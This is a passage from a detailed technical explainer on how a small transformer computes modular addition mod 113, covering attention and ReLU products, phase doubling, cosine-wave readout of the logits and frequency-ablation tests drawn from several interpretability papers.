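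Setting the output of all the heads to zero raises the loss to 24.3, much worse than the chance level of 4.73, because the network then produces the same confident logits for every pair. However, this removes the copied waves as well as the products, and no method of adding could work without the copied waves. The test therefore shows that the network needs attention to bring a and b together, but it does not show whether the heads also need to multiply.

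We can't answer that question with the linear replacement either, because it keeps the products. A more direct test would be to fix every A at 0.5 in the trained network. This would keep the average of V(a) and V(b) but remove all of attention's products, so any rise in the loss would measure how much the network depends on them.

Evidence from other networks is mixed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that trainable attention acts as only a weak non-linearity. Most neurons in their first MLP layer received little more than a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, and only a few also received a wave in *a* + *b*. The notes to Welch Labs' video about the algorithm, *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025), report the opposite impression, with more evidence of products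 in attention than in the ReLU neurons, but give no measurements. The network in the video used frequency 4, which is not one of the main network's key frequencies, so it came from a different training run. Networks may well differ in how much of the multiplication their attention heads do.

### Products that attention does not supply

In the main network, the roles of the heads suggest that attention supplies clear products at only two of the five key frequencies. No head has attention weights that vary at frequency 14 or 41. Two heads vary at frequency 42, but their products cancel. This is an inference from the fitted weights, not an experimental result. If it is right, the ReLU neurons must do the multiplying at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

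These three frequencies involve most of the MLP. When Balcells sorted the neurons by their main frequency, the groups were as follows:

| Frequency k | Neurons | Clear product from attention |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | No |
| 35 | 93 | Yes, from head 0 |
| 41 | 145 | No |
| 42 | 87 | No, heads 1 and 3 cancel |
| 52 | 64 | Yes, from head 2 |
| No single frequency | 79 | – |

Of the 433 neurons with a clear frequency, 276 (about 64%) have frequencies for which attention provides no clear product. These include the largest group, the neurons for frequency 41.

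Even at frequencies 35 and 52, attention cannot do all the multiplication. For the 113 pairs in which a = b, its products are zero at every frequency, and the neurons receive only the separate waves cos(wa) and sin(wa). The correct answer is 2a, so the neurons have to compute cos(2wa) and sin(2wa).

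## How ReLU neurons produce waves in the sum

In the main network, the neurons have to do much of the multiplying, and their activations contain the necessary products. Nanda and colleagues fitted the activation of each of the 512 neurons with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency w_k, again written as w. Such a polynomial combines a constant, the waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. For 433 neurons (84.6%), the polynomial explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing these neurons' activations with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and did not change accuracy.

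The polynomials describe a neuron's output but not how ReLU produces it. ReLU only passes its input on or replaces it with zero, so it is not obvious how it could produce a product of cosines. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for one-layer transformers with constant attention and P = 59. These networks have four heads and 512 neurons, like the main network, but every head always gives the two numbers equal weight, so attention cannot multiply anything and all the products must come from ReLU.

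### Averaging two points on a circle

With constant attention, the MLP receives the average of what the heads copy from a and from b. At each key frequency this is the midpoint between two points on a circle, with coordinates

½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

½[sin(wa) + sin(wb)] = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

Zhong and colleagues had already described this averaging step. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre of the circle at half the summed angle. Its distance from the centre is the difference factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is 1 when a = b and close to 0 when the two points are nearly opposite.

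The arithmetic is the same for any modulus, so the example 70 + 50 = 7 (mod 113) still works. At k = 52, the two numbers have positions 24 and 1, in steps of 1/113 of a turn. Their midpoint is (0.62, 0.51), which is in the direction of position 12.5, half of 7's position, 25. The difference factor is 0.80. At the other key frequencies of the main network it is 0.07 (k = 14), 0.82 (k = 35), 0.69 (k = 41) and 0.21 (k = 42), so a pair that gives a weak signal at one frequency can give a strong one at another.

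The midpoint's direction alone does not identify the answer. The numbers 3 and 4 also add up to 7, but at k = 52 their midpoint points to position 69, opposite 12.5. Their positions, 43 and 95, add up to 138, which is a full turn more than 25, so halving the sum puts the midpoint half a turn from 12.5. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because twice 12.5 is 25 and twice 69 is 138, which is also position 25.

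### How ReLU doubles the angle

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the midpoint's two coordinates. Any such sum is a single cosine with some phase φ, so apart from an overall scale the input to the neuron is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos t, where t = w(a+b)/2 + φ

ReLU cuts off the negative half of this cosine. What remains still repeats once per turn of t, but it is no longer a pure wave, and its Fourier series contains higher harmonics, which are waves at whole multiples of the original frequency:

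ReLU(cos t) = 1/π + ½ cos t + (2/3π) cos 2t − (2/15π) cos 4t + (2/35π) cos 6t − …

In decimals, the coefficients are 0.318, 0.5, 0.212, −0.042 and 0.018. The second harmonic is the useful term. Its angle is 2t = w(a+b) + 2φ, so it is a wave in the sum a+b at the full frequency w, with its phase shifted by 2φ.

The coefficient of cos 2t in ReLU(cos t) is the integral of ReLU(cos t) cos 2t over a full turn, divided by π. Only the interval from −π/2 to π/2 contributes, because the activation is zero elsewhere. On that interval, cos t cos 2t = ½ cos t + ½ cos 3t, so the integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3 and the coefficient is 2/(3π).

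The difference factor carries through unchanged, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, the minus sign shifts t by half a turn, which shifts 2t by a full turn and leaves the second harmonic as it was. The neuron's wave in the sum is therefore

(2/3π) · |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)

The same series explains why degree-2 polynomials fit ReLU neurons so well. For an ideal neuron that receives only the midpoint, the separate waves in a and b account for about 74% of the variance over all pairs. A wave in a + b and a wave in a − b account for about 11% each. Both are combinations of products of waves in a and b, so a degree-2 polynomial captures about 96% of the variance, even though the neuron does not compute a polynomial.

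This also means that only about a ninth of such a neuron's variation is the wave in the sum. The rest helps little in finding the answer, and a test on the main network is consistent with this. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the neurons' polynomials that form sum waves at the key frequencies, the loss fell by 77%, to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸. By the rough conversion, that adds about 1.5 to a lead of 20.

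### Adding up neurons with different phases

The unmodified network has to get rid of the other terms by combining neurons. A neuron's effect on the logit for c is its activation times its entry in the neuron-logit map W_L. Yip and colleagues found that these entries also form a wave, cos(wc + ψ), at the same frequency as the neuron's input, and that the output phase ψ is twice the input phase φ. Multiplying the second harmonic by this wave gives

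cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) · cos(wc + 2φ) = ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½ cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)

The first term on the right does not contain φ. It is the same for every neuron at that frequency, so it grows as the network adds neurons together, and it is largest when c is the right answer. All the other terms contain some multiple of φ and cancel if the neurons' phases spread evenly round the circle. If there were infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over a full turn of φ:

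∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

The factor 2/3 comes from multiplying the second harmonic's coefficient, 2/(3π), by the ½ from the product formula and by 2π, the length of the turn. Yip and colleagues therefore describe the MLP as doing numerical integration. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the logit is the sum of these areas, which approximates the area under the curve.

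A few neurons are enough for a good estimate. The largest unwanted terms contain φ, 2φ, 3φ or 4φ. If five neurons have phases 72 degrees apart, the cosines and sines of each of these multiples add up to zero across the neurons. The table shows five such neurons at k = 52 for 70 + 50, with their weights for the right answer, 7, and for a wrong candidate, 0. It leaves out the difference factor.

| Phase φ | Input cos t | After ReLU | Weight for c = 7 | Weight for c = 0 |
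|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 72° | −0.37 | 0 | −0.72 | −0.81 |
| 144° | −1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 216° | −0.24 | 0 | −0.88 | 0.31 |
| 288° | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.43 | −0.81 |

Only two of the neurons are active. Multiplying each activation by its weight, adding the products, and scaling the sum by 2π/5 (the width of each rectangle) gives 0.63 for candidate 7 and 0.10 for candidate 0. The exact integrals are 0.67 and 0.12.

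The small errors come from higher harmonics that five phases cannot cancel, the largest of which is 4.8% of the signal. Adding neurons does not always reduce these errors. With six evenly spaced phases, part of the fourth harmonic remains at 20% of the signal, because phases half a turn apart give identical even harmonics and the six neurons have the same effect as three.

Zhong and colleagues gave a similar construction with absolute values, based on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons with opposite phases add up to an absolute value, so this formula takes four neurons. A second set of four, shifted by 45 degrees, supplies the sine of the summed angle. Together, the two sets amount to eight evenly spaced phases, and the largest leftover term is 8.6%. They found that trained networks use a more complicated version with more terms.

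### Evidence from trained transformers

The account requires each neuron to work at one frequency, its output phase to be twice its input phase, and the phases to be spread around the circle. Yip and colleagues checked all three in one network, whose key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the input to ReLU and over 98% of the variance in the output weights. The input and output frequencies almost always matched. The main network shows a similar match. In the columns of W_L for its 44 frequency-14 neurons, only the sine and cosine of frequency 14 are of notable size.

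Phase doubling was also precise. At frequency 12, the line ψ = 2φ fitted the neurons' phases with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The evidence for even spacing is less direct. Neighbouring phases at frequency 12 were 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons, but the standard deviation of the gaps was 0.049. Random phases would have gaps about as irregular. Even so, the neurons' weighted sum came within 3% to 5% of the integral at all four frequencies. By a rough calculation, the sum of 116 equally weighted neurons with random phases would typically differ from the integral by about 25%, so the trained weights must offset much of the irregularity. Yip and colleagues point out that the errors from a crowded stretch of phases and a sparse one next to it partly cancel, but they could not fully account for the accuracy. The error bound they proved from the weights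 is much larger than the error they measured.

They then repeated the checks with other random seeds, for 151 networks in all, and the results were more mixed:

- In 100 networks, input and output frequencies matched for every neuron, leaving aside those whose largest component was a constant. In another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons had a mismatch.
- Of the 100 networks with a full match, 78 showed phase doubling with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency.
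- In 54 of the 100, the average gap between phases was larger than the standard deviation of the gaps, which was the team's test for roughly uniform phases.
- The 100 networks had 358 combinations of network and key frequency. In 295 of these (82%), all the measured integration errors were below 0.1.

The spacing test is weak, since random phases would also fall close to its threshold. The small integration errors are better evidence, because they directly measure whether the unwanted terms cancel. The account describes most of these networks, but a sizeable minority have at least some neurons that don't fit it.

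### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

Averaging over phases does not remove the difference factor, because it is the same for every neuron at a given frequency. When a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, the whole contribution from that frequency almost disappears. The factor also favours particular wrong answers. It is itself a sum of waves in a − b, beginning 0.64 + 0.42 cos(w(a−b)), and multiplying these two terms by cos(w(a+b−c)) gives

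0.64 cos(w(a+b−c)) + 0.21 cos(w(2a−c)) + 0.21 cos(w(2b−c))

The last two terms raise the logits for c = 2a and c = 2b, with a third of the strength of the correct term. For 70 + 50 these candidates are 27 and 100.

Yip and colleagues found that their networks partly correct for this. Besides its main wave, a typical neuron's input contains a smaller wave at twice the frequency, with a phase of about 2φ + π. Across the other seeds, the second-largest frequency was double the main one in about 84% of neurons.

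The effect of the smaller wave is easiest to see by writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The first half passes the wave on unchanged. After multiplication by the output weights and summing over phases, the wave adds a multiple of

−cos(w(2a−c)) − cos(w(2b−c)) = −2 cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

The left side subtracts the unwanted support for 2a and 2b. The right side shows that the same term raises the correct logit when the two points are opposite, because cos(w(a−b)) is then −1. The term lowers the correct logit when a = b, but the main signal is at full strength there. A purely linear route through the neurons therefore helps with addition, even though it could not compute a wave in the sum by itself. It also makes the logits depend less on a − b, which makes it harder to choose between the clock and pizza accounts.

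### Networks without attention

Phase doubling also appears in networks without attention. He and colleagues trained a two-layer, fully connected ReLU network with 512 neurons on all 529 pairs for P = 23. The network adds the one-hot vectors for a and b and applies the same input weights to both, so its neurons receive the same kind of sum as with constant attention. After training, each neuron had one frequency, and its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase. The neurons' weights were similar in size, so no neuron dominated the total.

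He and colleagues also measured how evenly the phases were spread within one frequency group. They averaged the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ over the group and found all the averages close to zero. These multiples appear in the largest unwanted terms of the ReLU series, so the averages measure cancellation more directly than the gaps between neighbouring phases do.

This network used all 11 available frequencies, whereas the transformers rely on a few key ones. It was also trained on every pair, so the results show how it computes sums but not whether it generalises.

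To test the role of the second harmonic, the team replaced ReLU with other functions after training and left the weights unchanged. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, its accuracy dropped to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. Applied to cos t, the first three functions all produce the second harmonic, cos 2t. For example, cos² t = ½ + ½ cos 2t. The other two do not, since cos t contains only the first harmonic and cos³ t only the first and third. The network therefore needs a function that doubles the angle, but that function does not have to be ReLU.

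For the squared activation, He and colleagues derived the logits exactly, assuming that every frequency has the same number of neurons, that the weights are balanced in size and that the phases cancel as required. The logits then have a peak at the right answer and, when a and b differ, peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. These false peaks are higher relative to the correct one than they are with ReLU, because squaring the activation also squares the difference factor.

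The difference factor depends on a and b sharing the same input phase in each neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied two-layer networks with separate input weights for the two numbers and P = 113. Most of the experiments used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but ReLU gave similar results. In neurons that had settled on one frequency, the output phase tended towards the sum of the two input phases. Phase doubling is the special case in which the input phases are equal.

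With separate phases φ₁ and φ₂, the size of a neuron's signal depends on |cos((w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2)|. A pair that gives a weak signal in one neuron can therefore give a strong one in another neuron at the same frequency. Wang and colleagues proved that if the two phases are independent and uniformly random, a ReLU neuron's average contribution to the logit for c is

(4/3π²) cos(w(a+b−c))

which does not depend on a − b at all. They also proved that a network built this way gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof shows that such weights are sufficient for modular addition, while the phase measurements show that trained networks approach a similar arrangement.

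### Products from attention and from ReLU

Other networks form their products before the activation function. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* examined a single-layer diffusion transformer trained with P = 23. The model receives pictures of letters standing for two residues and generates the picture for their sum. In the version with one fixed picture per residue, the attention weights and the copied values each contained mainly first-degree terms, such as cos(wa), at four frequencies. The feed-forward layer (the MLP) contained mainly products of waves in a and b.

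The feed-forward measurement was taken at the input to GELU. Only a linear map separates that point from the output of attention, so the products must already have existed when the signal left the attention layer, where attention weights multiply values. Projecting the same input onto directions associated with the correct output picture also recovered the sum waves, with an FVE of 0.87 to 0.96. This is evidence that attention performs the multiplication, but it does not show how the activation function itself would produce a sum wave.

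The main network probably combines both methods. Yip and colleagues' derivation does not cover the whole network, because its attention is trainable. The derivation should still apply at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, where attention seems to supply no clear product. At frequencies 35 and 52, the neurons' second harmonics add to sum waves that attention has already supplied. Comparing the input and output phases of the main network's neurons at each frequency would directly test whether it combines the methods in this way.

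## Reading out the answer: the logits as a sum of cosine waves

After the MLP, the main network's neurons contain the sum waves cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at each key frequency, where w again stands for w_k. The network still has to score 113 candidate answers. The neuron-logit map W_L does this with one more angle formula:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

A matrix can compute the products on the right side. Each candidate c has its own row in W_L, so the network can store cos(wc) and sin(wc) as constant weights. For candidate 7 at k = 52, these are 0.18 and 0.98. The network multiplies the two sum waves by these constants and adds the results, which requires no further non-linear step.

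The formula is also the dot product of two points on the unit circle, one for a + b and one for c. It equals 1 when the points coincide and −1 when they are opposite. For 70 + 50 at k = 52, the point for the sum is (0.18, 0.98). Candidate 7 has the same point and scores 1. Candidate 23 has the point (−0.86, −0.50) and scores −0.65.

Each candidate's logit is the total of these scores over the key frequencies:

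logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

where α_k is the strength of frequency k.

### The ten directions of W_L

If the network reads out its answer this way, the row of W_L for candidate c should have the form

Σ [cos(w_k c) u_k + sin(w_k c) v_k], over the five key frequencies

where u_k and v_k are lists of 512 weights, one per neuron, that are the same for every candidate. Five frequencies need ten such lists. A matrix with this form has rank 10, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same ten lists. A matrix of W_L's size could have a rank as high as 113.

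Nanda and colleagues found u_k and v_k by taking the Fourier transform of W_L over the candidates. They then rebuilt W_L, which has 57,856 entries, from these ten lists alone. The norm of the error (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was under 0.55% of the norm of W_L, or about 0.003% when both norms are squared, as in FVE.

This means that only ten weighted sums of the neurons' activations have any real effect on the logits. But the structure of W_L concerns only c, and does not show how those sums depend on a and b. To find out, Nanda and colleagues calculated all ten for every pair of inputs and took their two-dimensional Fourier transforms. The table gives the sums with the lowest and highest FVE:

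| Wave in W_L | Two largest terms of the weighted sum | Nearest sum wave | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w₁₄c) | 44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b) | 44.1 cos(w₁₄(a+b)) | 93.2% |
| sin(w₅₂c) | 64.5 sin(w₅₂a) cos(w₅₂b) + 64.5 cos(w₅₂a) sin(w₅₂b) | 64.5 sin(w₅₂(a+b)) | 98.2% |

The cosine waves in W_L are matched with cosine waves in a + b, and the sine waves with sine waves in a + b, as the formula requires. At frequency 14, the coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6 are not exactly opposite, so the two terms also produce a wave in a − b with an amplitude of 0.5. That wave accounts for only about 0.01% of the variance, so the missing 6.8% must come mostly from other terms, each too small to appear in the table.

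These percentages are far above the sum wave's share of about 11% in a single ideal ReLU neuron, so most of the unwanted terms must cancel when the network combines its neurons. Frequency 14 has the lowest FVE, the fewest neurons (44) and no clear product from attention. Either the small number of neurons or the lack of a clear product could leave more unwanted terms uncancelled, although nobody has tested this.

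*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports similar results for a recurrent network, which takes in its inputs one at a time and updates a hidden state. The paper starts with the singular vectors of the unembedding matrix, the directions along which that matrix acts most strongly. These directions match individual frequencies, even though finding them requires no Fourier transform. The paper then projects the final hidden state onto them, fits the results with sum waves, and concludes that the network uses the same algorithm.

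### Why one frequency is not enough

A single wave ranks the right answer first, because no other candidate shares its position on the circle, but the lead is small. At k = 14, the closest candidates are those 8 above and 8 below the right answer, each 1/113 of a turn away. They score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985 and the right answer scores 1, a lead of only 0.0015. The lead is the same at every other frequency, since changing the frequency only changes the order of the candidates around the circle.

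A network could enlarge this lead by scaling up its logits, but a single wave would need an amplitude of more than 10,000 to match the main network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Five equally strong waves at the key frequencies would each need an amplitude of only about 6.8. Weight decay penalises the large weights that a single wave would require.

Several waves together distinguish the right answer better than one, because candidates that are close together at one frequency are usually far apart at another. The table shows the sum as the key frequencies are added one at a time, each with a strength of 1. "Distance" means how far a candidate is from the right answer, counted around the cycle of residues.

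| Frequency added | Its score at distance 8 | Its score at distance 16 | Closest rival so far | Lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | distance 8 | 0.0015 |
| 35 | −0.99 | 0.96 | distance 16 | 0.045 |
| 52 | −0.42 | −0.65 | distance 48 | 0.53 |
| 41 | 0.82 | 0.34 | distance 39 | 1.10 |
| 42 | 0.99 | 0.94 | distance 16 | 2.41 |

Nanda and colleagues illustrate the effect with the first three frequencies. Frequency 35 sharply lowers the score of the rival at distance 8 but hardly affects the one at distance 16, which frequency 52 then lowers. (Their paper gives −0.56 for frequency 52 at distance 16, but the cosine is −0.65, which slightly strengthens their argument.) With all five frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest candidates score 2.59. For 70 + 50 = 7, those candidates are 23 and 104.

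Judging by the amplitudes of the ten weighted sums, the waves at frequencies 42 and 52 in the main network are about 1.5 times as strong as the other three. If the strengths keep these proportions but still add up to 5, the lead rises slightly to 2.53, and the closest rivals are at distance 22.

### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues ask how the number of frequencies should depend on the modulus, and they compare the readout to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers meet the first condition and seven meet the second, but only 10 meets both. In the network, each frequency gives the highest scores to a group of neighbouring candidates on its circle, and only the right answer is certain to score near the top at every frequency.

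Their theorem models the logits as a sum of m equally strong waves with randomly chosen frequencies. With modulus n, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The proof treats a candidate's positions on the m circles as a point in m-dimensional space. A wrong candidate is hard to distinguish from the right answer if its point is close to the right answer's on every circle. Each extra circle reduces the probability of this by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong candidates grows only in proportion to n. The number of frequencies therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

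The argument is partly heuristic. It approximates each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate near the top of the wave but poor elsewhere, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. The number of frequencies it gives depends heavily on δ and ρ. With δ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, the condition simplifies to m > ln n. For n = 113, ln n is about 4.73, so the smallest m is five, the number of frequencies in the main network. With ρ = 0.9, the formula gives seven. The match with the main network is therefore weak evidence, and the more useful prediction is that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with n.

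The formula also suggests that the main network's frequencies are unusually well spread. Their lead of 2.41 is 0.48 per wave, and random frequencies would need m = 11 for a 50% chance of doing as well. The choice of frequencies may affect how large a network's weights must be to produce large logits. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found that networks with the same architecture differed considerably in the total weight size they needed for a given logit. They suggested different key frequencies as a possible reason, but did not test this.

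McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in transformers trained with moduli from 7 to 4,013 and in networks without attention with moduli up to 4,999. A logarithmic curve fitted the counts closely. Networks that relied on a single frequency were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings. Networks that learned more frequencies had larger leads on average.

### Using every frequency

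The number of frequencies needed for a reasonable lead grows logarithmically with P, but a network can get a larger lead by using every frequency. With P = 113, all 56 waves at a strength of 1 add up to 56 for the right answer and −1/2 for every other candidate. The lead is 56.5, or about 1 per wave, which is twice the lead per wave from the five key frequencies.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about two-layer networks that square their neurons' inputs. If such a network has at least 4(P − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin, every frequency must appear in at least one neuron. The margin is the correct answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer, for a given size of weights. For P = 113 the theorem requires 448 neurons. The main network has 512, so a shortage of neurons probably does not explain why it uses only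 five frequencies. However, the theorem does not cover transformers, and as He and colleagues point out, it uses a non-standard measure of weight size.

When such a network uses every frequency, He and colleagues call its logits a "flawed indicator". A perfect indicator would give the right answer a high logit and all the others the same lower one, as the sum of 56 waves does. Here the squared difference factor adds false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b. If all 56 waves have a strength of 1 before this factor, the logits for 70 + 50 are 27.75 for the right answer, 13.6 for the false peaks at 27 and 100, and −0.5 for everything else. The right answer leads by about 14.1, a quarter of the lead a perfect indicator would give. Adding frequencies cannot remove this flaw, because the false peaks grow along with the true one. The network can still give the right answer a probability close to 1 if its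 logits are large enough.

He and colleagues also compared designs with the same number of neurons. Those that used every frequency, with balanced phases, had the largest gap between right and wrong logits, so it is puzzling that transformers learn so few. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer that received one-hot vectors directly learned nearly all the frequencies, of which there are about half as many as the modulus. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful. They describe the reason as an open question.

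### Fitting the logits with five numbers

Besides testing W_L and the neurons separately, Nanda and colleagues tested the logits themselves. The main network produces 113 logits for each of its 12,769 input pairs, or 1,442,897 in total. As functions of a and b, these logits have only twenty Fourier components of notable size, which are the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b at each of the five key frequencies. They then fitted all the logits with the formula Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)), choosing the five strengths α_k by least squares. The formula explained 95% of the variance.

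Replacing the network's own logits with the fitted values lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. By the rough conversion between loss and lead, this adds about 1.6 to a lead of 20. The loss probably fell because the formula depends only on a + b − c, so it gives every pair the same lead. The network's own logits also contain the other 5% of the variance, which can reduce the lead for some pairs, and the pairs with the smallest leads dominate the average loss.

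A good fit with cosine waves would mean little if the formula could use all 56 frequencies, because a constant plus a sum of all 56 waves can match any function of a + b − c that takes the same value at distance d above and below the right answer. One such function is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, which a lookup table could produce. This function contains all 56 waves equally, so any five would explain only 5/56 of its variance, or about 9%. The main network's 95% is therefore strong evidence that its logits come from a few frequencies and that it is not simply storing the right answers.

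The distinction matters for a measure that Varma and colleagues used to separate a network's general solution from its memorised answers. They treated the logits as a single vector with 113³ entries and projected it onto the directions of all 56 waves, so they didn't need to know the key frequencies in advance. They acknowledge that the projection can also pick up memorised answers, because memorisation raises the right logits on the training pairs too. For example, if a table raised only the right logit, and only for the 30% of pairs in the training set, about 30% of its variance would lie along the 56 directions, but less than 3% along any five of them.

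The fit also limits how much the logits can depend on a − b. If each wave in the logits were multiplied by the full difference factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the five-wave formula would explain only about 81% of the variance. It actually explains 95%, which is still consistent with a weaker dependence.

Replacing the logits with the formula is a less demanding test than it may appear, because when P is prime and the strengths are positive, a sum of these waves always peaks at c = a + b and nowhere else. Sager and colleagues fitted cosine waves of this kind to the logits of their networks for P = 31, and the fitted function alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair, but positive strengths would be enough to guarantee that result. The loss is more informative than accuracy because it also depends on the size of the strengths, which come from the network's logits. In the main network, the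 five waves alone are strong enough to account for the very low loss.

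## Removing frequencies to test the account

The formula fits the main network's logits well, but a good fit does not prove that the network computes them that way. Frequency 31, for example, is large in the embedding but hardly appears in the neurons.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss the same problem for much larger networks. Under the criteria they adopt, an internal pattern represents something only if it plays a causal role in the network's behaviour and helps explain why the network succeeds. Nanda and colleagues tested for a causal role by deleting or replacing parts of the main network's computation and measuring the loss again.

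### How a frequency ablation works

For a single candidate answer c, the logits for all 12,769 pairs form a table with 113 rows for a and 113 columns for b. A frequency ablation changes these tables in four steps:

1. Apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform to each candidate's table, which gives 12,769 coefficients.
2. Set the chosen coefficients to zero for every candidate.
3. Transform back to get a new set of logits for every pair.
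4. Compute the loss from the new logits and compare it with the original loss.

The weights stay the same and there is no further training, so the network cannot adapt to the deletion.

Each frequency has eight components of its own: a cosine and a sine in a, a cosine and a sine in b, and the four products between them. The five key frequencies therefore have 40 components, or about 0.3% of the total.

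### Deleting one frequency at a time

Nanda and colleagues deleted each of the 56 frequencies, one at a time. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss markedly, but deleting any of the other 51 did not hurt performance.

Balcells ran a similar test on the saved copy of the main network, removing one group of neurons at a time. The neurons in each group share a key frequency and affect the logits almost only through it, so removing a group comes close to deleting its frequency. Before any removal, the loss over all pairs, not just the test pairs, was 2.02 × 10⁻⁷.

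The clock formula predicts how much damage each removal should do. For the predictions below, the strengths of the five waves are inferred from the amplitudes of W_L's ten weighted sums. The only adjustment is a common scale factor, chosen so that the five waves together give the starting loss. The leads are in the same units as the full lead of 2.53 for these strengths.

| Frequency removed | Closest remaining rival | Lead left | Predicted loss | Loss measured by Balcells |
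|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | distance 22 | 1.56 | 0.00014 | 0.00020 |
| 35 | distance 24 | 1.29 | 0.00041 | 0.00046 |
| 41 | distance 48 | 1.08 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | distance 39 | 0.95 | 0.0037 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | distance 16 | 0.67 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

The predictions rank the five frequencies correctly and come within about a third of each measured loss, even though the largest loss is more than a hundred times the smallest. Frequency 52 matters most because the other four waves all give fairly high scores to the candidates at distance 16.

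Even the largest of these average losses, 0.024, means that the network gets at most 3.5% of pairs wrong. When it gets a pair wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, so that pair's loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. Removing the group for frequency 14 gives a limit of about 0.03%, or three pairs in the whole table.

The network therefore needs every key frequency to reach its very low loss, but it can still get most sums right with any one of them removed. The formula implies this too, since any four of the waves still add up to a peak at the right answer. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* reports that recurrent networks are also robust to the removal of individual frequencies.

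### Keeping only the key frequencies

Deleting a frequency tests whether the network needs it. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the key frequencies are sufficient by keeping the 40 components at those frequencies and deleting the other 12,729. The loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸.

The 40 components include more than the clock account needs. At each frequency, they include separate waves in a and b, and four products that can form waves in a − b as well as a + b. The result therefore shows that the key frequencies are sufficient, but not that the waves in a + b are sufficient by themselves.

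Balcells kept only the sum waves at the five key frequencies and each candidate's average logit. The loss fell by a factor of about 190, from 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁹. This is much lower than the 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ that Nanda and colleagues obtained by replacing the logits with five fitted waves, even though the two sets of logits should be very similar. Balcells does not explain the difference. Both tests support the view that the sum waves are sufficient, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

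Other networks can need a larger share of their frequencies. Sager and colleagues ranked the frequencies in their networks' input weights by strength and kept only the strongest. With P = 31, there are 15 frequencies. Networks trained by backpropagation with the Adam optimiser needed an average of 6.7 to recover 95% of their full accuracy, and networks trained with a different learning rule, DFC, needed 9.3. An average of 9.3 is more than half of the available frequencies, though Sager and colleagues describe both sets as small.

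### Tests on the neurons

Ablating the logits changes only the network's output. Nanda and colleagues also intervened one step earlier, on the activations of the 512 neurons. The table compares these tests with the 40-component test and with removing the skip connection around the neurons. The last column uses the rough conversion between loss and lead, starting from a lead of 20.

| What remains after the intervention | Test loss | Change in lead |
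|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Logits: the 40 key-frequency components | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.2 |
| Neurons: polynomials for 433, the other 79 unchanged | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.03 |
| Neurons: only sum waves at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.5 |
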